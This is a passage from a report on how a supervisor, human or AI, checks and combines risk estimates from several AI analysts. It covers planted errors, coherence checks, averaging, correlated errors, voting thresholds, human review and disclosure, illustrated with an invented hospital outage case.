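Gu and colleagues had more success when they trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. A supervisor can use the brief to tell analysts to check this first, although an instruction may work less well than training. A risk analyst that lacks a fact can name it and give a wider range instead of refusing to answer.

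These studies measured how often individual models fail. To find shared errors, a supervisor also needs to know how often the analysts fail together. If three analysts each miss 35% of planted statements independently, all three will miss a given statement about 4% of the time, or less than once in 20 briefs. If all three miss the same five out of 20, either they share a weakness or those five statements were unusually hard to spot.

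Planting a mistake requires the supervisor to know that it is false, so nobody will think to plant a false belief that the supervisor and the analysts share. The altered briefs also need to stay separate from the real evidence, so that an invented fact does not end up in the final report.

### Coherence checks

Some errors can be found without knowing any outcome, because an analyst's probabilities contradict one another. Suppose an analyst in the invented hospital case, asked in separate sessions, gives 85% for no closure, 11% for a closure of less than 48 hours, 6% for one of 48 hours to a week, and 3% for a longer one. Exactly one of these must happen, but the probabilities add up to 105%, so at least one is too high. If every analyst's total exceeds 100%, the analysts share a tendency to overestimate the probability of the outcomes they are asked about.

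*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes another check, which uses conditional probabilities. If an analyst gives attackers a 50% chance of entering the network, a 40% chance of encrypting the critical systems once inside, and a 30% chance of doing both, at least one of the three figures is wrong.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turns such contradictions into a single score. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists only if the probabilities behind the odds are incoherent. The score is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. It also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In one case, a model gave a stock's return a 40.00% chance of falling in one range, 38.33% in the next, and 81.67% in either.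 The last figure is 3.34 points higher than the sum of the other two, and changing each of the three by 1.11 points would remove the contradiction.

In one test, 15 models answered questions about the next day's return on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit guaranteed by betting against a model's contradictions ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in one session, its contradictions almost disappeared. The supervisor therefore has to ask related questions in separate runs, because an analyst that sees them together may make its figures consistent without making them more accurate.

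The method is attractive for rare or distant risks because it can be used without knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average scores of 0.7% to 0.8%. But the score is measured in percentage points, so it understates contradictions between small probabilities. An analyst that puts the same disaster at 0.1% in one session and 1% in another would score 0.45%, even though the second estimate is ten times the first. The four hospital outcomes that add up to 105% would score 1.25%. For rare events, the supervisor should look at the ratio between the estimates.

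Passing a coherence check is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. If all the analysts wrongly believe that the hospitals' backups are offline, their figures for each step and for the whole scenario can be consistent with each other and still be far too low.

### Changes of wording and evidence

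An estimate should stay the same when the supervisor rephrases the question and change when the relevant evidence changes. Testing this requires giving the analysts two versions of the brief that differ in only one respect.

Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B. The model's incoherence increased significantly when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. It increased most when the user expressed optimism or made an uninformed guess of 70%, and some remarks raised it about tenfold. Without these remarks, 95% of the model's answers were identical in five repetitions, so a supervisor who had only repeated the question would have thought the estimates very stable.

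The experiment used one model and measured contradictions between answers, not how far each estimate moved. To find a shared weakness, the supervisor has to check whether several analysts' estimates move in the same direction. Suppose the invented hospital brief includes last year's estimate of 20%, and one new run of each of the three models gives estimates that are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 higher in log-odds than before. Given the variance within models found earlier, 0.045, two ordinary runs of a model typically differ by about 0.3. The average change across three models would typically be 0.17 by chance, so an average rise of 0.6 suggests that the models are all susceptible to the figure.

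Changing the evidence can reveal what the analysts all depend on. If every report cites the same insurer's survey, the supervisor can remove it and run the analysts again. A large drop in all the estimates would show that the reports depend on the survey, but not that the survey is wrong. The supervisor can also add a fact that should raise the estimates, such as a failed backup test. If no analyst raises its estimate, they may all be ignoring the evidence and repeating a figure they started with.

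These tests miss beliefs that are wrong but firmly held. If the models wrongly learned in training that hospitals usually reopen within a day, they may repeat it under every wording, so their estimates can be stable and still share a large error.

### Comparison with outside estimates

The most direct way to check the ensemble's answer to the real question is to compare it with an estimate from a different kind of source, allowing for the uncertainty in both. In the invented hospital case, the engineers' 30% and the ensemble's 8.3% are 1.56 apart in log-odds. Suppose the engineers' estimate has a standard error of 0.5, which gives a 95% range of about 14% to 53%. The variance of the ensemble's average, calculated earlier from the differences between its models, is 0.197. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.25 + 0.197), or 0.67, so the gap is 2.3 times its standard error. That is more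 than chance would readily explain, although a variance estimated from only three models is rough. Either the analysts share an error or the engineers have made one, and the supervisor needs to compare their reasons to find out which.

Human estimates can help find an error that the models share only if people don't make the same error. In Spiro's data on questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT, the models overestimated the probability of yes on health questions by 12 percentage points, while human forecasters underestimated it by 2, so a comparison would have exposed the models' bias. On technology questions, people shared the models' 25-point overestimate, so the comparison would have seemed to confirm the models' answers. These figures are based on only 34 health questions and 16 technology questions.

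People may also consult chatbots before giving their own estimates. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but the effect was not significant after he allowed for their movement towards the eventual outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it does not rule one out. If a supervisor wants an outside check, the human experts should work without AI and without seeing the ensemble's reports.

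Loss records don't depend on a language model's judgment, but they have gaps. An insurer's claims leave out uninsured hospitals and losses too small to claim, and old records may not reflect new methods of attack. Estimates from few records are also imprecise. If 50 comparable hospital groups had no closures in a year, the annual probability could still be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Such records would be consistent with Model A's estimates of 4% and 5%, but they would give the supervisor a reason to question Model C's 15% and 20%, unless this hospital group is unusually exposed.

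A separate quantitative model, such as a fault tree, can show that the ensemble's total is inconsistent with the measured probabilities of the steps. Those probabilities must come from tests, records or people, not from the analysts. But in the invented hospital case, the engineers could test every step of the known routes and still miss an attack through a supplier that neither they nor any analyst had considered.

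## What the supervisor does with the reports

The supervisor first confirms that the reports answer the same question and then investigates their disagreements. It combines the estimates only after that, because averaging hides mistakes that a reader could have noticed in the separate reports. It then decides what a person must review and writes the result.

### Before combining anything

Analysts can misread even a careful brief. Suppose that in the invented hospital case one report gives an 8% chance of a closure within two years, when the brief asked about one. If the risk is the same in both years, the annual probability is 1 − √0.92, or 4.1%, and the supervisor can use that figure. If the report covers only the largest hospital in the group, the supervisor has no simple way to convert its estimate into one for the whole group, and the analyst has to answer again.

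The supervisor also needs a rule for failed runs, and should either repeat them or leave them out. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that makes five forecasts per question and enters 50% for any that fail. When the other four forecasts are 95%, one failure lowers the mean from 95% to 86%. The distortion is worse for rare events. If Model A's first run had crashed and 50% had replaced its 4%, the mean of the six hospital estimates would have risen from 9.7% to 17.3%.

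The supervisor cannot settle every disagreement, so it should start with those that could change a decision. Suppose the hospital group would buy a second backup system if the annual probability of a closure exceeded 10%. The estimates from Models A and B are below 10% and Model C's is above it, mostly because A and C differ on whether the hospitals could reopen within 48 hours. A trial restoration of the backups could decide the purchase. If the threshold were 3%, all six estimates would support buying the system, and the supervisor could leave the disagreement unresolved.

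### Three ways to average

The table compares three common averages, first for the invented hospital estimates and then with one estimate replaced by an extreme one.

| Invented hospital estimates | Median | Mean probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported (4, 5, 6, 8, 15 and 20%) | 7% | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% in place of 4% | 7% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| 90% in place of 20% | 7% | 21.3% | 14.1% |

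The median does not depend on how extreme the outlying estimates are, which helps when some answers are careless. In forecasts that Alur and colleagues used for comparison, the median forecast of about 49 members of the public had a Brier score of 0.145, against 0.159 for their mean. Among expert forecasters, about eight per question, the two were nearly equal (0.111 and 0.112). But an outlier may come from the one analyst that found something important. With only three models, the median of the models' averages is just the middle model's average.

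The mean probability is appropriate if one of the models is right and the supervisor has no idea which. Its Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores, which is not guaranteed for the log-odds mean. The log-odds mean is appropriate if every estimate is a noisy reading of the same quantity and analysts are about as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by it. That is often a reasonable assumption for rare events, so the log-odds mean is a sensible default. However, a single estimate near zero can drag it down, as in the second row, so the supervisor should question such estimates before including them. If the three averages fall on different sides of a decision threshold, the final report should give all three.

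### Weighting models instead of runs

Suppose the supervisor runs Model A twice more and again gets 4% and 5%. Averaging all eight runs in log-odds lowers the result from 8.3% to 7.1%, although the ensemble has no new model or evidence. With enough runs of Model A, the result would approach A's own 4.5%. Averaging each model's runs first and then averaging the three models keeps the result at 8.3%.

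Extra runs make Model A's own average slightly more precise, so in principle it should get slightly more weight. With the variances estimated earlier, 0.568 between models and 0.045 within them, the weighting that gives the most precise estimate assigns Model A 33.8% instead of 33.3%. The result is 8.2%, and equal weights for the models are close enough.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject the same items several times. They assumed that a hidden score lies behind each vote and estimated the correlation between these scores. For repeated votes by one model, the median correlation was 1.00. Taking the majority of three such votes hardly improved on a single vote.

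The supervisor can also base weights on the analysts' past accuracy. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. He fitted weights to 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that were settled after all the models' training had ended. The weighted forecasts had a lower Brier score than any single model and than simple averages such as the median. A neural network did about as well as a logistic regression, so a simple weighted combination was enough.

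Old questions can mislead a supervisor who uses them to fit weights, because some models may have learned the answers. In Douven's full set of questions, the large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than the small ones. On questions whose answers no model could have seen, the gap was 8.9%. A supervisor with only a few dozen reference questions, or with questions whose answers the models may have seen, is safer with equal weights, unless one model is clearly better than the rest.

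### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1. The argument for it is that when analysts have different evidence, averaging their forecasts does not add that evidence together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen it land heads once gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts saw the same toss, 2/3 is also the right combined forecast. If they saw different tosses that both landed heads, the right forecast is 3/4, which is about 1.6 times as far from 50% in log-odds.

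The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the analysts share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a combined forecast needs no extremizing when the forecasters have identical information, and needs more as their information overlaps less.

In the invented hospital case, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns 8.3% into 2.6%, which is lower than any of the six estimates. If the analysts read the same documents and learned from similar training text, the adjustment is unjustified because the supervisor would be counting the same evidence more than once.

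The adjustment could be wrong even if each analyst had separate evidence, because 50% is a poor starting point for a rare event. Suppose 3% of comparable hospital groups have such a closure each year, and every analyst started from that figure. An average of 8.3% means their evidence raised the estimate. Combining separate evidence should raise it further, to 13% if the distance from 3% in log-odds is multiplied by the same factor of 1.5, but the usual formula lowers it.

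Another reason to push forecasts away from 50% is that language models hedge. Alur's team corrected for hedging with Platt scaling, which they show is mathematically equivalent to a form of extremizing. This reason can apply even when the analysts have the same information, but it requires evidence that they hedge on questions like the one at hand. A supervisor should extremize a small probability only if reference questions about similarly rare events show that the analysts' estimates are too high.

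### How many votes are enough

Some questions need a yes or a no, such as whether to accept the claim that the hospitals' backups would survive an attack. A simple majority is the natural rule only if both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose five independent analysts are each right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A vote of 3 to 2 for the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, a vote of 4 to 1 by 64, and a unanimous vote by 1,024. If the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, and wrongly trusting the backups is ten times as bad as wrongly doubting them, the supervisor should require at least four votes for the claim, because the votes must multiply the odds by more than 10.

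Li and Hai studied how this threshold changes when the analysts' errors are correlated. In their basic model, each analyst has a hidden score

Z = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) ε,

and approves a proposal if Z falls below a cutoff. W is common to all the analysts and ε is separate for each. The strength of the common part, ρ, can differ between good proposals and bad ones. This ρ describes the hidden scores, so it is usually higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. At ρ = 0.6, close to the average that they measured between open models from different families, the majority of an endless number of analysts who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong on 14% of questions.

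Li and Hai tested a more flexible version of the model on 174,384 votes. The 28 AI models judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct judgment was known for every item. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate accuracy and correlation, and the other half to test the rules. A rule's loss was the share of good proposals it rejected plus a multiple of the share of bad ones it accepted. The multiple ranged from ¼ to 4 and reflects how common bad proposals are and how harmful it is to accept one.

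| Rule | Average loss (×100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Threshold chosen by cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Threshold chosen by cost, allowing for correlated errors | 50.77 |

Considering how bad each mistake would be supplied 82% of the improvement. Allowing for correlation between the models supplied the rest and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. So a supervisor can still gain most of the benefit without an estimate of the correlation. The size of the gain may differ for analysts who write full reports, because the models in the main test gave one-word answers, without extended reasoning, to items from standard benchmarks.

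A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. In Li and Hai's example, nine analysts each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Each extra approval strengthens the case for a proposal when errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals, but if errors are sufficiently more correlated on bad ones, nine approvals out of nine are weaker evidence than eight.

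A simplified version of the hospital case shows why. Suppose nine analysts judge whether a hospital's backups would survive an attack. When the backups are sound, each analyst independently approves them 75% of the time. When the backups are faulty, each analyst approves them 25% of the time on average. At one faulty hospital in ten, an outdated document describes the backups as offline, and each analyst approves them 97% of the time. At the other faulty hospitals, each approves them 17% of the time.

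| Invented example | Backups sound | Backups faulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of nine approve | 22.5% | 2.1% | 10.6 |
| All nine approve | 7.5% | 7.6% | 1.0 |

Approval by eight of the nine analysts is good evidence that the backups are sound. Unanimous approval is no evidence, because the misleading document produces it as often as sound backups do. If the analysts also erred independently when the backups were faulty, nine approvals would multiply the odds that the backups are sound by almost 20,000.

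This reversal is probably uncommon. Li and Hai found that the average correlation between open models from different families was nearly the same for good proposals (0.58) and bad ones (0.60), although the gap was larger for some pairs of models. A supervisor should look for the reversal where one false source could reach every analyst.

### What to send to a person

The supervisor needs a rule for which cases to refer to a person, because referring every case would defeat the purpose of the ensemble. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) compared a system that used such a rule with a single agent. They tested it on 112 chatbot answers about suicide and self-harm, 44 of which were labelled unsafe. A first agent running on GPT-5 judged whether each answer was safe. Uncertain cases went to agents for business risk or legal compliance,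 and those still unresolved went to a person.

Their results have columns for n = 1, 3 and 5, where n is the number of times each agent labelled the same answer before the system took a majority vote, not the number of agents.

| Average of five repetitions | Single agent | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe answers passed as safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
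| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |

Joshi and Rudow report that the system reduced human review by a factor of up to 85. That figure compares an average of 17.2 referrals with 0.2, or one referral in five repetitions. The average number of unsafe answers that went undetected rose from 0.2 to 1.0, though the numbers are too small to show whether this was chance. The single agent and the larger system also had different instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding agents. It does show that a low number of referrals is not enough to judge a system by, because the system may be missing cases that a person should have seen.

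With three or five labels per agent, nearly all the unsafe answers that passed as safe had received both "safe" and "unsafe" votes. Referring every split vote to a person would therefore have caught most of them, but it would also have meant more referrals.

A person who reviews only split votes cannot catch errors on which all the analysts agree. In the earlier trap example, the five analysts agree on about 53 questions in 100, and about 6 of those 53 answers are wrong. Over 500 questions, checking a random tenth of the unanimous answers would add about 26 reviews and uncover about three errors. These checks would miss most of the errors, but they would show that unanimous answers are wrong far more often than the 0.1% expected if the analysts erred independently.

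For a single important assessment like the hospital's, the supervisor should refer the whole result to a person if

- the estimates fall on both sides of a decision threshold,
- an outside estimate conflicts with the ensemble's,
- the dispute is about values, or
- a wrong answer could cost lives, even if all the analysts agree.

### An AI supervisor

An AI supervisor can read every report in full and check every calculation at little cost. Its main weakness is that it may share the analysts' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using AI judges that chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When one judge is wrong, a second is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent, so a second judge acting as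 supervisor would miss most of the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves.

Choosing a supervisor from another company does not eliminate shared errors. Pairs of leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. These figures imply that a small model would object to a little over half of a leading model's mistakes and about a third of its correct answers. Its objections could prompt a closer look, but it should not make the final decision.

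Small models were more useful as additional voters. A panel of six leading and five small judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models from different companies. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the trio's (91.5% against 93.3%) on one dataset, but more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%) on another where the leading models did worse.

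Even a different type of AI may have the same weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models built for making decisions on how well they graded work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. But some of the supposed errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders, and two models are too few to represent decision models in general.

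*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that when errors are correlated, a supervisor should examine the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. Examining the reasoning is most useful when it contains something the supervisor can check against an outside source, such as a calculation or a citation. If a conclusion depends on a mistaken belief that the supervisor shares, reading the reasoning will probably not expose the mistake.

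### A human supervisor

A person can call the hospital's technicians, question the assumptions behind the brief and take responsibility for the decision. But people tend to trust a unanimous panel too much. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. Participants gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and could then change their answer. Each advisor was right 70% of the time. The table shows the results with three advisors when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

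| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer, advisors unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer, one advisor dissenting | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Accepted a correction, advisors unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Accepted a correction, one advisor dissenting | 46% | 31% | 37% |

A single dissenter made participants far more likely to keep a correct answer when the majority was wrong, but also less likely to accept a correction when the majority was right. Dissent made them more sceptical in general but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Three advisors led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks, but five were no better than three. When five advisors split 3 to 2, their advice did not significantly improve decisions.

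The advisors were simple statistical models whose reasons GPT-4o had put into words, and the participants were not specialists. The participants also made 50 predictions in about 50 minutes, so the results may apply better to hurried reviewers than to careful ones. But someone who has to approve dozens of assessments a day would realistically be hurried too.

Other experiments also found that people tend to follow AI advice more when it agrees. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. The AIs led teams to abandon a correct answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people relied more on AI advice when its parts agreed, even though the agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

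Agreement that develops gradually can be persuasive too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss questions with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents opposed them and most slowly when only one did. When the agents switched to the opposing view one at a time, people's confidence rose later but stayed high. The comparison does not isolate the effect of unanimity, because the number of opposing agents also changed.

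Asking a reviewer to write down an opinion before seeing the ensemble's answer is sensible, but it offers limited protection. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did this and still gave up most of their correct answers on the income task when the panel was unanimous. Lee and Lee suggest telling people later that the agents agree, though they did not test this. In the invented hospital case, the reviewer could receive the evidence and the disputed steps, and check the most important fact with the technicians, before seeing the six estimates.

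The two kinds of supervisor have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to divide the work between them. An AI supervisor can compare definitions, match scenarios, trace citations to their sources and repeat the arithmetic. A person can verify this work by checking a sample of it. A person should also choose the outside checks, decide questions of value and approve the final report. If nobody has time to check anything, human approval adds no evidence, and the report should state that nobody has checked the result.

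### What the final report discloses

A reader who sees only "8.3%, based on six AI assessments" would probably take the six assessments for six separate opinions, so the final report has to include enough information to correct that impression.

| Disclosure | Invented hospital report |
|---|---|
| Models and runs | Three models, named with their versions, each run twice on the same brief and evidence |
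| Contact between agents | Logs show no contact before the first estimates; no exchange afterwards |
| Combined estimate | 8.3%, the mean log-odds with equal weight for each model (median 7%, mean probability 9.7%) |
| Spread | 4% to 20%, with most of the variation between models |
| Reference tests | Average error correlation of 0.6 on 50 questions, so three models count as about 1.4 |
| Dissent | Model C's average is 17%, because it expects restoration to take more than 48 hours |
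| Human review | Names of the reviewers, what they checked and what they left unchecked |

The supervisor should calculate any margin of error by treating each model, not each run, as one observation. If the six hospital estimates were independent, the usual 95% range for their average would be 4.1% to 15.9%. With the three models as the observations, it is 1.3% to 37.8%, which still does not account for errors that all three share. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of AI systems. When they counted ten judges' votes on each item as ten separate observations, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item as one observation.

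The report should also say what the reference questions were about and how the supervisor tested for shared errors. If the supervisor ran no such tests, the report should say so instead of leaving the row out.

The report should include dissenting answers because one of them may be right when the majority is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That last figure overstates how much the group knew, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. A dissenting answer is therefore of little use without its reasons, which help the reader judge whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

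Disclosure alone may not change how people read the result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which people counted sources that depended on one another as separate confirmations, despite instructions to count only independent ones. Lee and Lee propose showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and pointing out when several agents reuse the same evidence, but they have not tested whether this helps. Until someone tests it, the safest place for the warning is beside the estimate. The hospital report could state first that three similar models gave an annual closure probability of about 8%, that one of them gave 17% because it assumed a slower recovery, and that a trial restoration of the backups would show which figure is closer.
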